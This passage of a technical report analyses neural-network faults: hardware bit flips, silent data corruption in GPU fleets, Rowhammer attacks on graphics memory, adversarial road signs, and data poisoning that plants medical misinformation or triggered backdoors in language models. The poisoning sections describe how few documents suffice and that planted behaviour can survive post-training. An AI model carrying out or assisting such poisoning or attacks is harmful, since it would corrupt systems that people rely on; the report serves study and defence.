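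These results come from one small detector, and a larger one might perform better on blurred pictures or misread different ones. The detector also misreads a fifth of clean pictures, which is far too many for airline use, even allowing for the strict scoring. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones might reject fewer good pictures.

The experiment also cannot show how the detector or the monitors would perform with a real camera, because the training and test pictures came from the same synthetic image generator and the researchers left out the dataset's real landing footage. The fog was an effect applied to finished pictures, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The experiment treated each picture separately, while an aircraft would take many pictures during an approach and could compare them. The experiment is good evidence of how monitors can fail,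 but its percentages should not be applied to aircraft or cars.

### From a picture back to a fault

Distribution shift is hard to classify as internal or external from the boundary viewpoint because it is a mismatch between data from the environment and data from the developers, and changing either could remove it. The ODD provides a way to decide which to call the fault. Dario and colleagues say that inputs outside the ODD typically result from interaction faults, which are external. They attribute inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution to limitations in development, such as training data that cover only part of the intended conditions. An in-distribution error may come from a development fault, a physical fault in the hardware or an attack.

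This rule works only if the ODD is clear, and it was not clear even in the experiment. The written ODD excludes fog, so every foggy picture violates it. But the pictures came without any record of the weather, so the ODD monitor checked only the cone and accepted the foggy pictures, which Dario and colleagues used to test the distribution monitor instead. The cause of a misread foggy picture is therefore an interaction fault under the written ODD, but a gap in the training data under the definition that the monitor applied.

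The picture alone is also not enough to identify the source of a fault. Dario and colleagues chose the corruptions to represent both external conditions, such as weather and light, and hardware problems, such as noise and poor calibration. A washed-out picture might come from low sun or from a camera whose exposure control has failed. A blurred one might come from mist on the window or from a loose lens. The detector receives the same pixels whatever the cause and may make the same mistake, but low sun and mist are external natural faults, while failed exposure control and a loose lens are internal hardware faults.

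An investigator would need evidence from outside the picture to tell fog from a loose lens. A second camera would help, since fog should affect both cameras and a loose lens only one. A weather report or the next day's pictures would also help. The distinction matters for the repair, because replacing the camera would fix a loose lens but not fog.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that most faults cannot be mapped directly onto the input. They can describe fog as a set of pictures, but not a mistake in the training code or a damaged memory chip. Such a fault may cause failures on pictures that look ordinary, and it is very hard to predict which ones. The three kinds of dangerous input are therefore useful for designing monitors, but they do not replace a classification of faults. "In-distribution error" in particular describes where a failure happened, but not what caused it.

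The Tesla crashes raise the same questions. If Tesla intended its software to work in fog and glare, as Musk's statement implies, a failure in those conditions suggests a development fault, perhaps too few foggy scenes in the training data. If Tesla did not intend this, the software should have detected that it was outside its ODD and handed over in time. In July 2026, NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its "vision failsafe", apparently the part that detects degraded visibility. It also asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct silences. These four counts would be enough to calculate rates much like the safety gain, availability cost and residual hazard of the runway monitors. A separate count would be needed to show whether the driving software itself was trained on enough fog.

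## Flipped bits in a neural network, by accident and by attack

A neural network can misread an ordinary picture because of a wrong number in the computer running it. The number may be a weight, which stays in memory, or an activation, a value that one layer calculates and passes to the next. A monitor that measures brightness or blur may detect fog or a loose lens, but it would miss a wrong number inside the computer because the picture doesn't change.

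### Where hardware errors come from

A particle can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip, as Airbus suspects happened in the A320's flight computer. As a chip ages, heat and current gradually alter its circuits until they sometimes give wrong results. A manufacturing defect is in the chip from the start, though it may not cause errors for months. All three are natural hardware faults, but only the defect arises during development, and only the particle comes from outside the system.

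Engineers also distinguish hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault, such as a particle strike, occurs once and does not persist. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell stuck at 1, lasts until someone replaces the part. An intermittent fault recurs in the same part, perhaps only when the chip is hot or when a weak circuit receives certain numbers. The taxonomy has no separate class for intermittent faults, but the weak circuit could count as a permanent fault that is dormant most of the time.

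An error can last much longer than the fault that caused it. If a particle changes a weight, the network uses the wrong weight for every picture until the computer reloads the correct one. A wrong activation usually affects only one picture, because the network overwrites it when processing the next.

### What one flip does to a number

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 bits for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

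(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f).

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 (01111110 in binary) and f is 0. The table shows how flipping one bit changes this weight.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

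Most of these changes are small compared with the sum of thousands of products that includes the weight. But flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, which makes its product far larger than the rest of the sum. Trained weights tend to be close to zero, and any number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, so nearly every weight has exactly one bit out of 32 that can make it enormous.

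Networks on small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. The leftmost bit of these integers counts for −128, so flipping it changes 5 (00000101) to −123 (10000101). This is a large change, but −123 is still a value that another weight in the network could have. An 8-bit network should therefore tolerate random flips better than a floating-point one.

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues flipped increasing numbers of random bits in two small 8-bit image classifiers until their accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. The most sensitive parts were each layer's running totals and the constants added to them, both of which need 32 bits. Their upper bits are normally unused, so flipping one produces a number far larger than any the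 layer should contain.

### How researchers test for flips

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a review of 220 articles, distinguishes radiation tests on the finished system, emulation of faults on the target hardware, and simulation of errors in software. Software simulation is the cheapest method. A program runs the network on a test picture, runs it again with one bit flipped, and compares the two answers. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probability that a flip changes the answer, but not of how often flips occur.

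In a radiation test, researchers run the network on the real chip in a particle beam and count the wrong answers and crashes. The beam also hits parts of the chip that no simulation includes. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests are realistic but expensive and hard to repeat. They also reveal little about which circuit a particle hit.

A beam test can provide a failure rate, which engineers usually express in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. Suppose a chip fails 50 times while 10^11 neutrons pass through each square centimetre. If about ten such neutrons per square centimetre arrive each hour where the chip will work, which is the right order of magnitude at sea level, the test is equivalent to ten billion hours of use and the failure rate is 5 FIT. Engineers can convert software results similarly if they know the flip rate. If a memory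 has 1,000 flips per billion hours and 2 per cent of them change the network's answer, they cause 20 wrong answers per billion hours, provided each flip affects one picture.

Testing every possible flip is seldom practical. A modest image classifier may have 93 million bits in its weights, so trying each one on 1,000 pictures would take 93 billion runs. Researchers therefore test a sample, and Bires and colleagues make it smaller by considering the stored values, since the same flip can affect two values very differently. For example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but 3 into practically zero. Their method groups values that respond similarly to a flip and runs most tests on groups that are common and hard to predict. It needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method, and on average 44.9 times fewer for activations and 11.2 times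 fewer for weights.

Like most such studies, theirs assumes that one fault flips one bit. This is reasonable for many particle strikes on memory but doubtful for faults in arithmetic circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a gate-level simulation of a production-class graphics processor that took over three million simulator hours. Most of the errors that flipped bits flipped more than one. Other errors turned the result into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number").

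### Pedestrians and cars in a traffic-camera study

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured how bit flips affect floating-point image classifiers. They first flipped one random bit among the weights for each picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Depending on the network, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of cases, and over 99 per cent of those errors came from flips in the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so flipping it must have made a correct answer wrong about 57 to 77 per cent of the time.

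They then retrained one of the networks on traffic-camera pictures with eleven classes, including pedestrians, bicycles, cars and empty background. Automated vehicles might one day rely on such cameras to see around corners. A misclassification counted as dangerous if it replaced a road user with something less vulnerable. When the flip was in a weight, the most common dangerous mistake was classifying a pedestrian as a car, which made up about a fifth of the dangerous cases. When a single flip was in an activation, the most common was classifying a pedestrian as background.

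The defence they tested, range restriction, relies on the worst flips producing huge values. The researchers ran the network on 83,000 training pictures and recorded the largest activation at each of several points. These maximums lay between 1 and 19, and they serve as limits when the network is in use. One version of the defence lowers any activation above its limit to the limit, and another replaces it with zero. Zero worked better for flipped weights, probably because a value at the limit is still as strong as any the network normally produces.

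Replacing excessive values with zero prevented over 99 per cent of the cases in which a weight flip caused the network to misclassify a pedestrian as a car. It also prevented over 91 per cent of the most common dangerous mistakes caused by activation flips. The method requires neither retraining nor a second copy of the network.

These are software simulations on 1,100 pictures that the network had read correctly before the flips. In the traffic-camera tests, Geissler and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits, which causes more misreadings than flipping bits of every kind would. The study is good evidence that range restriction works against huge values, but it does not test errors that leave every activation within its usual range.

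### Silent data corruption in large computing fleets

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware gives a wrong result without signaling an error. The best recent field data come from companies that train language models. They run thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) on one model for weeks or months, so they routinely see faults that the owner of a single GPU would probably never see.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, or about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for about 220 years between incidents, but a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

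Figures from other companies are similar. According to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs, and attributed 1.4 per cent of these failures to silent corruption in GPUs. That is also about one silent corruption failure every eight days, or roughly 310 per billion GPU-hours. Google reported one every one to two weeks in clusters of its own processors. The agreement is encouraging, but all these figures count only detected corruption.

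Lei and colleagues detected it partly with a check on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network. To check the product of two matrices A and B, the program adds up each row of AB. It then adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by those sums, which should give the same totals:

(AB)1 = A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones.

If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93, and multiplying A by the row totals of B, 11 and 15, gives the same numbers. If a fault changes the 50 to 18, the second row adds up to 61 instead of 93. This check takes much less computation than a second multiplication, but rounding can also make the totals differ. So when the difference looks suspicious, the program repeats the multiplication while the GPU would otherwise be idle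 and compares the results bit by bit. The whole detection system slowed training by only 0.86 per cent.

All the incidents came from permanent faults in particular GPUs, though none of the faults appeared every time. On one faulty GPU, the researchers trained the same small language model 50 times, and only one run went wrong. Whether the fault appeared also depended on the size of the numbers in the calculation. A general hardware test can easily miss such a GPU.

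Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of such devices. Repeating the training step that had gone wrong, with the same data, and comparing the suspect GPUs with healthy ones worked better. Error-correcting memory did not help, because the faults were in the arithmetic circuits and the results were already wrong when they reached memory.

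About a quarter of the GPUs showed their first corruption before deployment, and 40 per cent did so only about a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is ageing rather than manufacturing defects, and the vendor's analysis points to electrical resistance that drifts under heavy use. Their observation that a faulty GPU typically gets worse over time supports this. But some of the faults appeared in fewer than one in a million repetitions, so a GPU could have a factory defect for a year before anyone noticed. For some of these GPUs, it is therefore uncertain whether the fault arose in development or in use.

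Particle strikes seem to play a small part in these incidents. According to *ZenML's LLMOps database*, Meta's research found silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) also gives about one in a thousand machines for Meta. Neither source specifies a period, so these proportions cannot be compared with the rates per billion hours.

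Corruption during training can also leave bad weights in the finished model if nobody notices it, and replacing the GPU will not repair them. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy and defective machines, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that a fault injected in one place can seriously disturb training. At ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model, and at least six had sudden jumps in the training error, at different steps. If the model is the system being classified, such corruption is a natural development fault that affects data, so like fog it fits none of the 31 classes.

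### Thirteen chosen flips

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) studied bit flips chosen by an attacker rather than by chance. They wrote a program to search for the most damaging bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 selected bits reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

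There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so a natural fault will practically never hit a particular set. Many other sets would presumably be just as harmful, but the results of the random flips suggest that they are a tiny proportion of the total. Larger networks were no safer. ResNet-50, with more than twice as many bits, needed only 11 flips.

How much more damage chosen flips do than random ones depends heavily on the number format. In floating point, random flips can do almost as much damage as chosen ones. Rakin and colleagues also tried the floating-point version of ResNet-18, and one flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight was enough to make it malfunction. If 100 random bits flip in 32-bit weights, the chance that at least one is a top exponent bit is 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96 per cent.

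Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the weights and could flip any bit, and they changed the bits in software rather than in a real memory chip. Their experiment is strong evidence that a few flips can destroy a network, but it does not show that anybody could produce those flips in practice.

### Rowhammer attacks on graphics memory

Later research has shown that attackers can flip bits in real graphics memory, though with less choice of which bits. Memory cells are so close together that repeatedly accessing some rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring ones, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for years. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. In their scenario, the attacker is another user of the same GPU, for example in a cloud service, and never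 touches the hardware.

They produced only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. So few flips would be of little use for the 2019 attack, which needed to flip particular bits. But the networks they attacked used 16-bit floating-point weights, in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A single flip reduced the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent.

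Under the five viewpoints, the attack is an operational, external, human-made, malicious hardware fault, the same classification as heating a memory chip with a hairdryer. It is a hardware fault even though the attacker uses a program, because the program acts on the electrical charge in the memory. The vulnerability is the memory's susceptibility, which is a nonmalicious hardware fault from development.

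The 2025 experiment assumed that the GPU's operator had switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which typically protects memory in airliners. On these cards, ECC probably covers memory in blocks of 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but it may miss three. NVIDIA recommended switching ECC on, and for about a year that was enough to stop the known attacks.

In 2026, ECC was no longer enough on some cards. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA GPU models with ECC off and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. Some blocks had two flips, and two blocks had three. With ECC on, the researchers caused an uncorrectable error on an A6000 about once an hour, and each error stopped the GPU until a reset. They could also take control of the host computer. They reported the problem to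 NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August.

The attack caused no flips on the newer cards tested, or on cards with two other types of memory, HBM and GDDR6X. HBM is common in large data centres, so the attack's success on other cards does not show that the processors running the biggest language models are vulnerable to it. They may still be vulnerable to other attacks, which nobody has ruled out.

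### Which defence works against which source

How often uncorrectable errors occur depends heavily on the source of the flips. An attacker caused one an hour, but random, independent flips would cause them much less often, because two rarely fall in the same 16-byte block. At the rate of 60 flips per gigabyte per hour that SIDC cited for aircraft during the peak of a solar storm, a 48-gigabyte card would have such a pair about once a month, assuming the memory corrects single flips every hour. At a tenth of that rate, it would have one about every nine years. Real particles sometimes flip neighbouring bits together, so these estimates are too optimistic, but they show why ECC is a much better defence against radiation than against an attack.

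Training a network to tolerate flips has the same limitation. Vinck and colleagues injected random flips during training and assumed that hardware protected the sensitive 32-bit parts. With an accepted accuracy loss of one per cent, one of their networks could withstand three times as many flips as before, and the other over 50 per cent more. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues trained a network with one flipped bit at a time, but their attack still succeeded because the search could always find other bits, among 93 million, that the training had not made safe.

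The table compares the main defences. Some entries are inferences from how a defence works, because few researchers have tested the same defence against every source of faults.

| Defence | Particle strike | Worn or defective GPU | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC in memory | Corrects most flips | No help if the arithmetic is wrong | Insufficient on some cards |
| Limits on activations | Good against huge values | Good against huge values | Probably weak against chosen flips in 8-bit weights |
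| Training with random flips | Helps | May help | Failed in the 2019 study |
| Repeating the calculation | Good, if the stored data are intact | May need another GPU | No help if the weights are already wrong |
| Replacing the GPU | No lasting benefit | Removes the fault | No help if the new one is the same model |
| Keeping other users off the GPU | No help | No help | Removes the opportunity for other users |

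It may also help to protect the most sensitive layers first. In one test by Rakin and colleagues, 20 flips in the first layer of a network reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, whereas 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85 per cent. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to devices that divide a network among several processors. It measures each layer's sensitivity to random flips and takes this into account when assigning layers to processors. In simulations with five networks, accuracy under random flips was on average 9.81 percentage points higher than with a division that ignored faults. The network took 2.38 per cent longer to run and used 3.34 per cent more energy. The paper excludes deliberate attacks, and an attacker who knew which processor ran each layer could choose bits accordingly.

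They also note that natural disturbances and attacks can corrupt bits in similar ways. A weight that has changed from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38 has the same effect on the network whether a neutron or another customer's program flipped the bit, so an investigator needs other evidence to find the source. If the same GPU keeps producing wrong results when a calculation is repeated, a defect or wear is likely. A sudden rise in ECC-corrected errors while a stranger is using the card suggests an attack, and Lin and colleagues recommend that administrators watch for such a rise. A particle may have caused a single flip that never recurs, but as with the A320, investigators usually reach that conclusion by ruling out other causes.

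## Malicious faults in training data and on road signs

An attacker has to run a program on the same hardware to flip bits in a network's weights, but other attacks need no access to the computer. Someone can corrupt the network during development by publishing false text where developers are likely to collect it. Once the network is in use, someone can change what its camera sees.

### Medical misinformation in training data

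Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately puts harmful material into this text. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested how data poisoning affects language models' medical answers in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

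Researchers simulated a data-poisoning attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an American health agency's summary of the study. The dataset was the Pile, and TechSpot reports that the work covered 60 topics from three medical fields. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research.

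Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing 0.001 per cent of the training data made a model produce 4.8 per cent more harmful content. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with text from 2,000 false articles. If 10 answers in 100 were harmful before, about 10.5 would be harmful afterwards if the increase is relative, or about 15 if it is in percentage points. Deciding which answers are harmful also takes medical judgement, so a difference of this size depends partly on who judges them.

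NYU Langone names GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the models the researchers attacked. This can't be literally true of GPT-4, because only OpenAI could retrain it. The researchers presumably trained their own models on the altered data.

The standard medical benchmarks, which are mostly collections of exam questions, did not reveal the poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025) reports a similar result. Its poisoned models scored close to clean ones on three such collections, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. This is probably because an exam covers all of medicine, while the false text covers only a few topics. If the poisoning changes the answers to five questions out of 1,000, the score falls by half a percentage point at most, which is easy to mistake for chance.

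The New York researchers proposed a screen that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content, so about eight of every 100 harmful answers would still reach the user. Like the runway monitors, the screen is a runtime monitor, and its usefulness also depends on how many good answers it rejects. It works on the output of any model, whether the false information came from an attacker or an honest mistake.

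### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

The number of articles needed to make up 0.001 per cent of a dataset grows with the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, it would take 200,000 articles of the same length. If the effect depends on the number of articles rather than their share, 2,000 might still be enough.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including some of every size, received about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest of these had far more clean data than the smallest. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular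 string of characters, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 at every size.

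They found much the same with a different planted behaviour, switching from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In one fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies this result. It also studies fine-tuning, using a model that learns to answer in German for one particular name. In one series of runs with 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent at every amount of clean data, up to 400,000 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than the amount of clean data only above some minimum, which can depend on that amount.

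The rule may also not apply to medical misinformation. A trigger is a string that rarely appears in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. But clean data contains many true claims about vaccines that contradict the false ones, and a larger dataset probably contains more true claims. The share of poisoned data may therefore matter more for such misinformation than it did for gibberish.

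The share certainly seems to matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without poisoned text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which varied with the model's size and the stage of training. If a were 1.5, for instance, a share 100 times smaller would do 1,000 times less damage. They did not test triggers, so this is not a replication of the 2025 study, and the two results are compatible. A few hundred documents can plant one specific behaviour while leaving general quality almost unchanged, which is another reason why ordinary benchmarks miss them.

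### What later training and other defences can remove

Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. They also did not test whether the behaviours would survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. In the German test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted behaviour can survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights.

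Defences applied after training have had partial success. *SCOUT* (2025) tests one on small medical models fine-tuned on poisoned data. In seven medical chatbots, the attack worked between 31 and 100 per cent of the time without a defence and between 0 and 52 per cent with SCOUT. That is a large improvement, but a chatbot is not safe to use if the attack still works half the time.

Developers can also filter the text before training. This would help against every kind of planted behaviour, but a filter has to detect a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, and some of them may look ordinary.

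### Classifying poisoned data

Poisoned text enters a model during development, but it comes from outside the developer's organisation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes one such route. Outsiders add content to other people's web pages, developers collect the pages, and some of the content survives the developers' filters. The 2004 taxonomy has no class for this because it treats every development fault as internal.

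One solution is to recognise two faults in two systems. The first system is the developer's training operation, which is already in use when it collects the text. For that system, the poisoned text is an operational, external, malicious software fault, like a virus, and the weak filter is the vulnerability. The operation fails by producing a model with a planted behaviour. The second system is the finished model, for which the planted behaviour is an internal development fault. It closely resembles a logic bomb because it stays dormant until the trigger appears, although nobody on the developer's staff put it there.

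The objective is harder to establish. As TechSpot notes, the web already contains a vast amount of medical misinformation, and existing models have learned from some of it. A person who sincerely believes that a vaccine is dangerous may publish an article identical to an attacker's. A model would learn the same thing from both, but only the attacker's article is a malicious fault. Banning the attacker's accounts would stop only the attacker, while a good filter or the knowledge-graph screen would work against both sources.

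### Altered signs in front of commercial cars

Small printed patterns can make a neural network miss or misread a traffic sign. Most researchers tested this in the laboratory, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs could fool a commercial car "in a consistent manner in real-world driving conditions".

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested that idea more widely in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They used four of these five cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not say which four because of an agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

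The researchers reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a network from detecting a sign. They knew nothing about the software inside the cars, so they designed each pattern on a publicly available network and relied on it working on other networks too. Two such networks, three attacks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

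Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67 per cent, and both worked all three times. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6 per cent when a pattern designed on one network was tried on another. The published success rates also predicted results on the cars poorly. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the two that worked had published rates of 18.9 and 46.1 per cent. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, the only one that recognised both kinds of sign.

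With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three in about one case in 16. The overall rate is more reliable than any single result, but the 30 combinations involve only four cars and overlap heavily. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so the results may not apply at road speed or at dusk. They recorded whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not whether it would have stopped.

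### Why the cars resisted better than expected

Wang and colleagues think one major reason may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. Suppose there are n such opportunities on the approach, and the attack fools the network at each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

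- the probability of hiding a real sign is p^n
- the probability of making the car register a fake sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the car misses a real sign 3 per cent of the time but registers a fake one 97 per cent of the time. Memory therefore protects against attacks that hide signs but makes it easier to fool the car with a fake one. Laboratory studies usually average results over many frames or distances, so they can report a 50 per cent success rate for an attack that would almost never hide a sign from a car with memory.

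But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car the researchers fooled had it. Another likely reason is that the cars' networks differ from the public ones the researchers used to design the patterns. An attacker who knew the car's own network might do better, although Wang and colleagues' calculations suggest that memory would still be a serious obstacle. It is unknown why one car's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable.

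The software around a network can also greatly change the effect of the network's mistakes. These cars keep an earlier detection in memory, so a later mistake often does no harm, whereas Uber's test car discarded its tracking history.

The table classifies the altered sign along with the poisoned data. All four faults are human-made.

| Fault | Phase | Boundary | Dimension | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
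| Poisoned text, for the training operation | Operational | External | Software | Malicious |
| Planted behaviour, for the finished model | Development | Internal | Software | Malicious |
| Altered sign, for the car | Operational | External | Software | Malicious |
| The network's susceptibility to the pattern | Development | Internal | Software | Nonmalicious |

The altered sign counts as a software fault because it affects the data the network receives rather than the hardware. The vulnerability is the network's susceptibility to such alterations, which is hard to remove. *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023) reports tests of a range of defences on image classifiers. None helped against every attack, and all of them reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

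### Whether attacks set an upper limit on natural failures

Meyers and colleagues also propose using attacks to estimate how often a network could fail without an attacker, since ordinary testing takes far too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, would need more than eight years to drive that long.

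They start from the idea that an attack is the worst possible small change to a picture. Dust, lens flare, low light and failing sensors also change pictures, and may by chance do so as harmfully as an attacker. Since no accident can be worse than the worst case, they conclude that the failure rate under attack is an estimate of the upper limit of the natural failure rate.

Three quantities help to test this argument. For a given set of pictures and a given set of permitted changes, let

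- N be the share of pictures that the network misreads because of natural disturbances
- W be the share for which at least one permitted change would cause a misreading
- A be the share for which the attack program finds such a change.

If every natural disturbance is one of the permitted changes, then N ≤ W. Also, A ≤ W, because a program cannot find a harmful change that does not exist. But these inequalities do not imply N ≤ A, which the claim requires. The true worst case W is an upper limit, but engineers can measure only A, which may be lower.

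Meyers and colleagues note that finding the strongest attack is at least NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general, and they cite evidence that defences usually do worse against attacks their inventors had not tried. The road-sign tests are an extreme example of an incomplete search. Three of the four cars resisted every attack, so A was zero for them, but this does not show that they never miss a sign in bad weather. Meyers and colleagues mostly used stronger attacks, designed with full knowledge of the network, so their gap between A and W should be smaller. A mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the network's answer would avoid the problem of incomplete search.

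Such a proof would still cover only the permitted changes, which researchers normally keep so small that a person would hardly notice them. Thick fog or a dirty lens can change every pixel a great deal, so even N ≤ W may be false for such disturbances.

An upper limit on the failure rate is also a poor guide to the actual rate. If an attacker can find a harmful change for every picture, the limit is 100 per cent, whether the network fails naturally once a day or once a century. Similarly, 13 chosen bit flips destroyed a network that 100 random ones barely affected. A high limit therefore does not show that a network is dangerous, although a low one would be good evidence that it is safe. Meyers and colleagues treat a high limit as if it were a high failure rate when they conclude from failures under attack that every network they tested falls short of the safety standards.

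The conclusion may well be right for a simpler reason. A network that misreads one ordinary picture in 100 and processes ten pictures a second makes a mistake about every ten seconds. If each mistake counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be far higher than any safety standard allows. A mistake usually doesn't count as one, because later processing can correct it.

### Checking the safety levels

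To compare networks with the standards, Meyers and colleagues define the failure rate as the number of misread pictures divided by the time, in seconds, that the computer takes to classify all the pictures. The rate therefore depends on the computer's speed. A network that misreads 10 pictures out of 100 and takes one second to classify all 100 has a failure rate of 10 per second. On a computer ten times slower, the same network making the same mistakes has a rate of one per second and appears ten times safer.

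They compare these rates with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The standard sets separate limits for functions that operate continuously, such as steering, and for those that act only occasionally, on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

| | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, continuous, per hour | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |
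| The same limits, per second | 2.8 × 10^−10 to 2.8 × 10^−9 | 2.8 × 10^−13 to 2.8 × 10^−12 |
| Meyers and colleagues, continuous, per second | 10^−10 to 10^−9 | 10^−13 to 10^−12 |
| IEC 61508, on demand, probability per demand | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 |
| Meyers and colleagues, on demand, per second | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

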